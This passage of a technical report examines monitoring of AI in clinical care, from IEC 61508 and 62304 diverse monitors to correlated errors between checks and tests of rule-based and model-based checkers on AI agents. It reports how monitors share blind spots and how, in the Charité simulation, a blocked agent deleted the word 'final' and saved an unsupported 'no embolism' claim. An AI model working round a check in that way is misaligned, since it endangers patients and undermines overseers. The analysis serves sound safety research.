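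One technique in the standard is the diverse monitor, a supervisory program that engineers write from a separate specification. Houtermans (2025) explains in *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* that the monitor can run on the same computer as the main controller or on a separate one. On the same computer, it needs its own memory and clock, and engineers should build it with a different programming language or tools. A separate computer gives stronger physical independence. The monitor also needs the authority to stop the controller, or it could detect a danger without being able to prevent it.

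Houtermans gives the example of a pump that doses chemicals. The controller proposes a flow rate about every 10 milliseconds. The monitor then checks that the message is intact, the rate is below a maximum, the rate hasn't risen too fast, and the measured flow is consistent with the command. If every check passes, the monitor lets the controller act once. Otherwise, it switches the pump off.

Copying this design into an insulin pump would be dangerous. The sample code limits how fast the flow can rise but not how fast it can fall, and its safe state is a stopped pump. That may suit a chemical process, but in the example from Hawkins and colleagues, the insulin pump harmed the patient by cutting the infusion without medical need. A command to cut the flow to zero would pass every check in this code. The monitor also doesn't check the readings the controller uses to calculate the flow, so it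 would not detect a false reading that led to a plausible rate.

The separate specification adds a form of independence that the six dimensions don't fully capture. Analog Devices' *Is Implementing Diverse Software Worth the Effort?* cites figures from the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which attributes few faults to the coding stage. The paper concludes that writing the software twice brings little benefit unless the specifications also differ. In the septic patient's case, a monitor derived from the document that sets the pump's target would accept the same loose target, even if another team wrote it for another computer.

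IEC 61508 also limits the benefit of adding a second element. According to Analog Devices, combining two elements can raise the SIL by at most one level, so two at SIL 1 can reach only SIL 2. The company guesses that the limit exists because the two may share hidden causes of failure, such as the same development tools.

The standard also grades the independence of people. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), calls for the software validation plan to be reviewed by an independent person at SIL 1, an independent department at SIL 2, and an independent organisation at SIL 3 and 4. A group inside the company can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from the developers'.

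These rules apply to the people who assess software, not to monitors in use, but a hospital could use the same scale to judge a monitor from the AI's manufacturer. The draft third edition adds requirements on levels of independence for safety assurance, according to the IEC. Under the guide from the 61508 Association, software at every SIL must also monitor its own sequence of operations and flow of data, so the main system must check itself even if it has a diverse monitor.

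### Segregation and external controls in IEC 62304

The standard IEC 62304 covers software in medical devices. The current text dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. A second edition is still in draft and may not appear until 2029, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation. The standard sorts software into classes A, B and C, with class C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury.

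For class C software, manufacturers have to identify any segregation between parts of the software needed to control risk, and state how they make it effective. Segregation prevents one part from disrupting another. Team-NB's *EN 62304:2006* (2015), guidance from an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, divides segregation into functional, logical (such as separate memory) and physical (such as separate processors) forms.

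The Johner Institute gives the example of one component that calculates a radiation dose and another that checks it. The second can catch a miscalculation by the first, but the two aren't segregated enough if the first can send a value that crashes the second. Even perfect segregation of this kind wouldn't protect against a faulty sensor, because both components could read the same wrong number.

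Protection outside the software can lower the software's safety class. According to MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle*, the class depends on the harm that remains possible after accounting for external risk controls, such as independent hardware that prevents harm even when the software fails. A mechanical limit on an insulin pump's flow might be one such control.

According to Team-NB, only hardware could lower the class under the 2006 text, and only by one level. Protective software took the same class as the system it protected, and a doctor's review of the output did not lower the class. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) introduced a risk-based approach to classification, so Team-NB's answers no longer determine how far a monitor can lower the class.

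### Safety arguments for machine learning

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) addressed machine learning directly in a set of safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, which they wrote for Britain's defence laboratory. Each template lists the claims a developer has to support, the evidence that could support them, and the reasons they might fail, called "defeaters". The main claim in the template for monitors is that the AI component, its guards and the recovery actions together keep the system safe.

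The template has three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks the conditions of use, such as whether the patient resembles the patients the developers tested the pump on. A health guard looks for signs of trouble in the model, such as a dose that changes sharply when the blood sugar reading changes slightly. A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with set limits. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that confidence computed as part of a model's prediction is diverse enough to serve as a monitor on its own, so developers would need an additional guard.

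Bloomfield and colleagues also require an analysis of whether the AI component and its guard could fail together, for example because they use similar input data. A developer can use different types of input or different computers for the two, or justify some dependence and allow for it when estimating confidence in the system.

Real independence can greatly improve accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a sensitivity and precision of 0.9, a majority vote raises both to 0.991. But if a type of object is missing from the training data, all five sensors may fail to identify it. The templates don't cover people acting as guards, so a hospital that relies on the nurse at the dashboard would need a separate safety argument.

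### Simple monitors and clinical judgement

A major argument for a separate monitor is that it can be much simpler than the AI system and therefore easier to assure. Dosing insulin well means considering many facts, and nobody can test every combination. Even if each of the 70 or so items a nurse checks had only two possible values, there would be 2⁷⁰ combinations, more than a billion trillion.

A monitor that only has to prevent the worst errors can be simple. One with three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the proposed rate exceeds a maximum, has only eight combinations to test. Real thresholds need more tests, but engineers can still examine the monitor far more thoroughly than the AI. If the monitor can reliably stop dangerous commands, the case for safety depends less on proving that the AI never issues them.

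The 61508 Association's guide makes a similar argument, that a smaller safety-related part is less likely to contain errors and should be easier to test. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of their guards because it could make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify. Houtermans warns that a monitor loses both simplicity and diversity if it reproduces parts of the controller.

However, the argument assumes that safe behaviour is simple to describe, which may not be true in clinical care. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that behaviour guards won't work for complex behaviour without clear limits, or may need limits that change with circumstances. For example, a vehicle's safe speed depends on the weather.

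A safe insulin rate also depends on the patient. A monitor could cap the pump at the usual maximum of four millilitres an hour, but that would withhold insulin from the patient in the Derby staff member's example, whose blood sugar was still 25 at that rate. Raising the cap to 12 millilitres an hour might help that patient, but it would allow three times the usual maximum for everyone else.

Designers could make the cap depend on whether the patient has sepsis or is taking steroids. Each added condition would make the monitor suit more patients, but it would also require data that might be wrong or missing and create more combinations to test. With enough conditions, the monitor would become a second dosing system, nearly as hard to verify as the first.

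Simple monitors therefore work best against errors that would be dangerous for almost anyone, such as continuing insulin when a separate sensor shows very low blood sugar. For a language-model agent, a fixed rule can block a drug on the patient's allergy list, but it can't reliably determine whether a message about chest pain calls for an ambulance. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that overly strict rules are also dangerous. A cap that repeatedly stopped insulin for a septic patient who needed more than the usual maximum would harm the patient.

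## How often two checks miss the same error

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two checks each miss a third of unsafe actions, together they could miss anywhere from none to a third, depending on how much their misses overlap.

### The joint-miss formula

Let *p*ᴀ be the share of unsafe actions that check A misses and *p*ʙ the share that check B misses. The share that both miss is

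P(both miss) = *p*ᴀ × *p*ʙ + Cov(A, B).

The covariance shows how much more often the two misses coincide than chance would produce. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the checks tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it in terms of the correlation ρ between the two sets of errors:

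Cov(A, B) = ρ × √(*p*ᴀ(1 − *p*ᴀ)) × √(*p*ʙ(1 − *p*ʙ)).

Whatever the correlation, the two checks together can't miss more than the better one misses alone.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 unsafe actions (an invented example), and an alarm from either of two checks stops an action. The agent's self-check catches 60 and a second monitor catches 70. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the actions, so 12 get through.

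Now suppose neither check can detect 20 of the actions because the patient's record is wrong, as with the unrecorded penicillin allergy. The checks still catch 60 and 70 actions, and their misses are independent among the other 80.

| | Wrong record (20) | Other actions (80) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check misses | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Second monitor misses | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Both miss, on average | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

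Nearly twice as many actions escape, although neither check has become any worse. The correlation between their misses is about 0.47.

Better software would barely help, because 20 actions would still escape even if the second monitor caught all 80 visible errors. A nurse who caught only half of the unsafe actions would do equally well if the nurse's misses were independent of the self-check's, since the two together would miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the unsafe actions.

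### Why separately built checks fail together

A wrong record is an obvious shared cause, but checks can also fail together without one. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985, with a model of programs that separate teams write for the same task. They gave each case *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. The teams don't communicate, so on any particular case two programs fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all cases, this becomes

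E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail on the same case if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some cases are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than this probability.

Suppose two teams write insulin-dosing programs. Each program has a 1% chance of failing on an ordinary patient and a 50% chance of failing on a septic one, and a tenth of the patients are septic. Each program then fails on 5.9% of patients. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.35% of patients, but they both fail on 2.5%, about seven times as many.

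Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs built by different methods, for which different cases may be hard. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the probability that both programs fail as the product of their failure rates plus Cov(θᴀ, θʙ), the covariance of their difficulty functions. The example of the 100 actions fits this formula, with a difficulty of 1 for both checks when the record is wrong, and otherwise 0.25 for one and 0.125 for the other.

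Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two can miss the same error less often than they would if their errors were independent. Giving two development teams different methods and information is therefore more useful than keeping the teams apart. For example, sepsis may be hard to detect for any program that reads the same patient record, but easier for a nurse at the bedside.

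### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the early 1980s, engineers commonly assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Some proposed running several versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

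Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true at a computer's limited precision. The common failures in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so having taken the same class doesn't explain them.

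A second program was still useful. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and an average pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as expected if the programs failed independently, but only about a fiftieth of the number of failures for a single program.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not apply to other programs. Theirs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it.

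### Shared errors among language models

Language models have more in common than those 27 programs, because many of them learned from much the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this difference may be because some wrong options were more tempting than others. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

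The correlations in newer models are close to the 0.47 in the invented example. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured averages of 0.46 and 0.38 across 15 models on two sets of questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows what such a correlation does to a panel. Nine models judged the logical relationship between pairs of sentences, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

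*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in eleven. However, people disagree on many of the items, and "wrong" meant differing from the majority of 100 people.

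Choosing models from different families seems to reduce shared misses only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim, which is close to what happens when a monitor approves an error. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the judgements another way, that share rose slightly.

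This follows from the joint-miss formula, in which the models' own error rates affect both terms and the correlation affects only the second. That second term accounted for about half of the shared errors. A hospital choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy on the hospital's own cases as well as who built it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small benefit from choosing groups of models for their diversity. Majority votes in these groups gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 in comparable groups.

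Language models answering medical questions also shared errors more often than they would have if they had erred independently. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 radiology questions and also combined some of the models into four groups of three. Without reference material, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions. If three models each had the average error rate of 26.5% and erred independently, all three would be wrong on 1.9% of questions, and they would choose the same wrong answer even less often.

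The errors were concentrated in a few questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. On 15 questions, more than half of the models gave an answer that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. On at least two questions, all 34 models failed.

Better information reduced these shared errors. The rate at which three large models all chose the same wrong answer fell from 7% to 2% when they received a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer, along with one distracting sentence. This is a best case, because the clinicians knew the answer when they wrote the explanation. Still, it suggests that a monitor with better information may be more useful than another model with the same information.

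Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 32 real cases, most of which required reading a scan or X-ray. All seven failed on the same 11 cases. If they had failed independently at the same rates, they would all have failed on about six. On one hip image, they all missed the same second fracture. No system expressed uncertainty in any case it failed, so a self-check that relied on uncertainty stated in the answer would have missed these errors too.

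The average correlation between two systems' failures works out to about 0.23, lower than in the general tests. Sharma and colleagues chose cases they expected the systems to fail on, so the failure rates and their overlap may not be typical of everyday care.

These studies mostly compare models that answer the same questions, which is only indirect evidence about monitoring. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested monitoring more directly, by inserting faults into records of what clinical agents had done. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses were independent, the two together would be expected to catch 96%, so there is no sign that they tended to miss the same faults. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, combining rules with a language-model checker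 also reduced severe errors by roughly the sum of their separate reductions, although about two-thirds of the errors remained.

### Measuring the overlap in a hospital

These results vary too much for a hospital to use them to estimate the covariance of its own two checks. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that each site measure how much clinicians' and models' errors overlap on its own cases before adopting a language model. It cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another.

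To measure the overlap, a hospital needs a set of actions that independent reviewers have judged unsafe, and a record of which of them each check missed. In the invented example, 100 unsafe actions would usually be enough to distinguish 12 escapes from 22 or 23. But if only one action in 1,000 is unsafe, finding 100 means reviewing about 100,000 actions. Reviewing only the actions that raised an alarm would be quicker but leave out the errors that both checks missed.

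Inserting faults deliberately takes less work, but it can hide how often both checks miss the same error. If testers change a dose in an agent's draft and leave the record correct, both checks can catch the discrepancy. The test leaves out the 20 actions that both checks miss because the record itself is wrong. To include such errors, testers would also have to corrupt some records, for example by deleting an allergy before the agent reads the record.

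Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "this dose is above the limit" and "this dose is not above the limit". Only one can be true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for the true rate of shared error, because the method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

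Life-critical systems are expected to fail very rarely. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent at such low rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for systems in which one of the two parts is very simple. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

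In their terms, a monitor is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in use. Let *p* be the probability that the main system fails in a given case, and *q* the probability that the monitor is not perfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ *p* × *q*.

In the proof, the main system and the monitor can both fail only if the main system fails and the monitor is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect monitor fails every time the main system does. Whether the monitor is perfect is fixed by its design and is the same for every patient, so it doesn't affect whether the main system will fail on a particular patient. They can therefore multiply the probability that the main system fails by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, even if some cases are much harder than others.

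Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 cases and assessors are 99% sure that the monitor is perfect. The bound on joint failures is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 cases. If the monitor were an ordinary program that failed in 1% of cases, this multiplication would be unjustified, because the two could fail together as often as once in 1,000 cases, and the monitor would then add nothing.

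Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for doubts about causes common to both parts, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood safety requirement. The bound becomes roughly *C* + *p* × *q*. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for *C*, which would double the bound in this example.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The monitor is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable.
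- The whole system has a safe state, and the monitor can put it there without the main system's agreement.
- The safety requirements given to the monitor are the right ones.
- The two parts share very little, and *C* covers whatever they do share.

Some medical devices come close. According to Littlewood and Rushby, some pacemakers and defibrillators have a simple hardware "safety core" that backs up their more complex software. A monitor that stops insulin when a separate sensor shows very low blood sugar might also qualify, although the sensor can fail and stopping the pump is safe only for a while. The bound covers only failures to act. A second part that can stop the pump can also stop it needlessly, so assessors have to analyse that risk separately.

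A monitor for the septic patient's insulin rate wouldn't meet these assumptions, because no simple requirement defines the right rate. A nurse and a second language model also don't meet them, because nobody would claim that either will never miss an error.

Even if a rule that blocks drugs on the patient's allergy list has perfect code, *C* would be far too large. Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in 1% of cases, and a fifth of those result from a wrong record that the rule also reads. The agent and the rule would then both fail in 0.2% of cases from this cause alone, which is 200 times the value that Littlewood and Rushby suggest for *C*. Improving the rule wouldn't reduce that figure, but asking patients about their allergies might.

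In *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference. This is more plausible for real equipment, but it doesn't address the problem of a wrong record or a wrong target.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to AI in general. They argue that testing alone can't provide very high confidence, and that nobody understands the inner workings of machine-learning systems well enough to supply the rest. They conclude that designers should trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with several layers of simpler systems. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers use training, internal safeguards and examination to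 try to establish that the AI itself behaves well.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both, because some guards can't work without AI. A self-driving car's guard, for example, has to recognise other vehicles. They suggest using different kinds of AI in such guards and placing simpler guards around them. An insulin pump is easier to guard, since a sensor can measure blood sugar without AI. Advice to patients is harder to guard, because a language model that interprets their messages may misread the same ones the agent does.

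## Rules, separate models and second sensors as monitors

Hospitals can use simple rules, separate models or independent measurements to monitor AI. A few lines of code can block a drug on the patient's allergy list, and a second language model can check a draft letter before it enters the record. Several image models can analyze the same brain scan, and a blood sample can show whether a pump's sensor is accurate. Researchers have tested the software monitors mostly in simulations and on stored scans, not on wards.

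### Fixed rules at the action boundary

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are software functions such as "save this note" or "order this drug". Each call has fields with set formats, such as the patient's number, the drug and the dose. A rule-based monitor intercepts the call before the tool runs, checks the fields against its rules, and allows or blocks it. When the monitor blocks a call, it usually returns a reason so the agent can correct the action and try again.

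Rules can also depend on what happened earlier. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor for European data-protection rules that logs each conversation as a sequence of labelled events. Before an agent sends a marketing email, the monitor searches the log for the customer's recorded consent. If it finds none, it blocks the email, even if the customer writes that they agreed yesterday. Similarly, a hospital could require a note of the call in the record before accepting an agent's claim that a consultant has been informed.

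A fixed rule can offer a guarantee that a language model can't. If the code is right, the allergy list is complete and every order passes through the check, no order for a listed drug gets through, whatever led the agent to propose it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails and tests them on three benchmarks, including MedAgentBench, a simulated health record. Across the three, rules could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and 95% of those enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, mostly on the fields of a tool call.

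When agents received the enforceable requirements only as written instructions, they violated them in 20% to 78% of tasks. On one benchmark outside medicine, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, so a better model helps but does not eliminate violations. The rules eliminated a large class of violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent gets clear feedback and can try a safe alternative, whereas an unchecked agent would finish with the wrong result. The health record test used only one agent model, so its evidence is narrower than these totals suggest.

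No rule could enforce the remaining 26% of requirements. That share is probably larger in clinical care, since advice about something like chest pain is hard to reduce to rules. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and found that 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify. Some required the agent to refuse anything unsafe without defining "unsafe". The few with precise requirements all tested agents with a narrow set of tasks.

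A rule also depends on the accuracy of the data it is applied to. In tests by Kahani and colleagues, which included a healthcare case, software had to label the kinds of personal data in messages written in ordinary text. No attack on the agent succeeded when the labels were perfect, but when about 10% of them were wrong, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the false-positive rate rose to as much as 16%. An agent that orders drugs through fixed fields avoids most of this problem, but if an agent writes "continue usual tablets" in a letter, something has to interpret the phrase before any rule can apply.

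### A separate model that reviews proposed actions

A reviewing model receives the proposed action, the documents behind it and instructions on what to look for. It returns an approval or an objection with a reason. Because it can interpret text, it may detect that a draft has turned "possible embolism" into "embolism", which a check of the fields would miss. However, its verdict is a prediction, so it might approve a drug that a rule would block every time, or object to a letter it approved an hour earlier.

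Some designs use a model to write the rules. *GuardAgent*, by Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes a separate agent that analyses a safety request, plans how to check it, and turns the plan into program code that runs against the monitored agent's actions. The code gives consistent answers, but the model that wrote it may have misinterpreted the request, so Hong and colleagues class the design as probabilistic.

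### The Charité radiology simulation

Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested rules and a reviewing model on the same clinical tasks in October 2026. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, AI agents recorded whether anyone had communicated a scan result, prepared the radiology part of a draft for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), or updated the status of a recommended follow-up scan. Three radiologists revised and approved 48 invented scenarios. Of these, 43 had a second version that added a plausible but misleading statement to an outside document, such as a transfer letter that gives the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

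That made 91 versions. Six agents worked through all of them under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 episodes:

- **Permissions only.** The system made ordinary checks, such as whether the agent may write to this patient's record.
- **Rules.** Eleven further rules checked, for example, that a cited document exists, is current and belongs to the right examination, and that the record supports any claim that something has been done.
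- **Rules and a model checker.** The model Gemma-4-31B also reviewed every action that passed the rules, looking for overstated certainty, wrong timing, contradictions and unsupported statements.

When an action was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice. A program that used no language model then compared all of the agent's structured output with the radiologists' reference answers. It counted errors that could immediately affect care, such as wrongly ruling out an embolism, as high-severity.

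| Safeguards | Episodes with a high-severity error | Tasks completed correctly | Blocks | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 60.1% | none | none |
| Rules | 16.7% | 63.4% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| Rules and model checker | 13.2% | 64.9% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

The rules and the checker together removed about a third of the high-severity errors, a drop of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). Adding the checker to the rules accounted for 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). The effect of the rules alone, an estimated drop of 2.8 points, is less certain because the interval runs from a drop of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5. In a second statistical model of the same data, however, the rules did reduce errors.

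All of these are averages across the six agents, from an exploratory analysis. The researchers had planned to analyze each agent separately, and in that analysis every interval included zero.

The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. With both safeguards, GLM-5.3's rate was 14.6%, still twice that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with neither. A hospital that buys a weak agent and a good monitor may therefore end up worse off than one that buys a better agent. However, the scenario ideas came partly from another Claude model, and this may have favoured Claude Sonnet 5.5.

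With both safeguards, the agents were blocked more than once per episode on average, and 404 of the 595 blocks stopped a correct action. About half of the unnecessary blocks in the rules-only setup came from a single rule, which rejected any status claim that had no defined check. The blocks caused little disruption in the simulation because the agents revised their own work. If each block went to a clinician instead, about two out of three would interrupt the clinician unnecessarily.

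A high-severity error still remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block. In one of these episodes, the hospital's own scan was awaiting a final report, and an automatic alert had flagged a possible embolism in the lung. The agent wrote that the patient definitely had no embolism and called this a final report, citing an outside scan from two days earlier. The rules blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent then deleted the word "final" and saved the rest of the entry.

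This example shows the limit of rules that check where a statement came from. The outside scan was real and belonged to the right patient, but it was the wrong evidence for the patient's current condition. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that had one, equally often whether or not they later made a high-severity error. More than half of the erroneous statements cited it. The agents had the information and misjudged it, and a rule that confirms a document exists doesn't check whether the document is right. With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of the misleading versions still ended in a high-severity error.

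The scenarios were synthetic, text-only and in German, so the error rates can't be carried over to a working radiology department. The comparison between setups is more informative than the rates, because every agent faced the same cases each time.

### The agent's own model and a stronger checker

Gemma-4-31B was also one of the six agents the Charité researchers tested, so in that case the same model was both agent and checker. They later retested two agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, as the checker.

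| Agent | Rules only | Gemma-4-31B as checker | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.9% | 17.7% (own model) | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.7% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Average | 19.8% | 16.1% | 18.2% |

The share of episodes with a high-severity error was on average 2.1 percentage points higher with the stronger checker than with the weaker one, with an interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher. The stronger checker led to 135 blocks and the weaker one to 240, and similar shares of them were justified (28% and 32%). The researchers suggest that the remaining errors involve misleading content that looks well supported, so a more capable checker reading the same documents gains little. This explanation fits the finding that better information reduced shared errors among medical models, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

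When Gemma-4-31B reviewed its own actions, errors fell by 4.2 points, slightly more than the average for the other five agents, but the interval ran from a drop of 11.3 points to a rise of 3.0. These results do not establish whether a model is a worse monitor of itself than of others.

The study wasn't designed to compare self-checking with independent checking. Only one agent had its own model as checker, and switching to Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed both the checker's identity and its strength. A proper test would have several agents checked by their own model and by a different model of similar ability. It would also need many more scenarios, because the interval for Gemma-4-31B extends about 8 points either side of the estimate. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so narrowing it to 2 points either side would take roughly 16 times as many, or more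 than 750.

The researchers also found that a model's size was a poor predictor of how well it would work as a checker. They gave each candidate 20 scripted examples of correct work. The much larger model gpt-oss-120b accepted only eight and took about 25 minutes per episode, while Gemma-4-31B accepted 16 or 17. These comparisons are approximate because the researchers were still improving the instructions at the time.

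### Why a check on actions misses omissions

A monitor at the action boundary runs only when the agent proposes an action. It can therefore find every proposed action correct and still miss one that the agent should have proposed but did not.

In one of the Charité scenarios, a routine scan reveals an unexpected embolism, and nobody has told the doctor who requested the scan. The agent should record both facts and ask someone to call the doctor. With permissions only, GLM-5.3 finished the task without asking anyone to call. A check of each saved statement would have found nothing wrong, even though the patient went without treatment.

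The simulation solved this by making completion an action too. Agents had to call a tool to report that they had finished, and the model checker looked for relevant omissions then or when the agent forwarded its work. None of the 11 rules required an item to be present. Across all three setups, 275 of the 502 high-severity violations arose at the completion report, 227 when the agent wrote its entry, and none while it was reading.

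Many of these were missing requests. The researchers recalculated their results, counting a missing request as less serious if the agent had at least named the open question. Under permissions only, the share of episodes with a high-severity error, averaged across the agents, then falls from 19.4% to about 12%. The agents often identified the problem but asked nobody to deal with it. Omissions may matter even more when a model gives medical recommendations. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) reports that they made up more than 80% of severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*.

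A completion check needs a standard for complete work. A rule can require a discharge letter to contain a drug list, a follow-up date and a warning about when to return to hospital. A reviewing model can also compare the drug list with the patient's chart. Neither is likely to notice that an unrecorded fact, such as a penicillin allergy, is missing.

Some tasks never finish, and an agent can also stop before it reports completion. The insulin pump runs for days, so there is no final report to check. Its designers could require it to submit a decision every five minutes, even if the decision is to hold the current rate, and have the monitor check each one. This would apply the method of Hawkins and colleagues to the pump while it is in use. For an agent that answers patients, a timer could alert staff to any message left unanswered after a set period, regardless of the message's content.

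### A panel of models that estimates reliability

A hospital often can't see how a commercial AI product reached its answer. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating a model's confidence need its training data, its internal settings or its intermediate results, which suppliers of closed products don't provide. A panel of other models needs only the same scan and the product's final answer.

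Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a panel of models at Stanford to monitor commercial software that detects bleeding in the brain. The panel consists of five image-recognition networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public head scans. Each network independently classifies a scan as showing a bleed or not, and the monitor counts how many networks agree with the commercial software. Low agreement is a signal for the radiologist to read the scan without relying on the software's result.

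They tested the panel on 2,919 scans from their own hospital, with a product that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The published counts can be arranged as follows:

| | Product wrong | Product right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one network disagreed | 454 | 848 | 1,302 |
| All five networks agreed | 138 | 1,479 | 1,617 |
| Total | 592 | 2,327 | 2,919 |

If any disagreement raised an alarm, the panel would have a sensitivity of 77%, a false-alarm rate of 36% and a precision of 35%. Nearly half of all scans would trigger an alarm, which is too many for a busy department.

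Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter thresholds with advice from radiologists. When the product reported a bleed, the panel advised caution if at most two of its five networks agreed. When the product reported no bleed, the panel advised caution only if all five disagreed.

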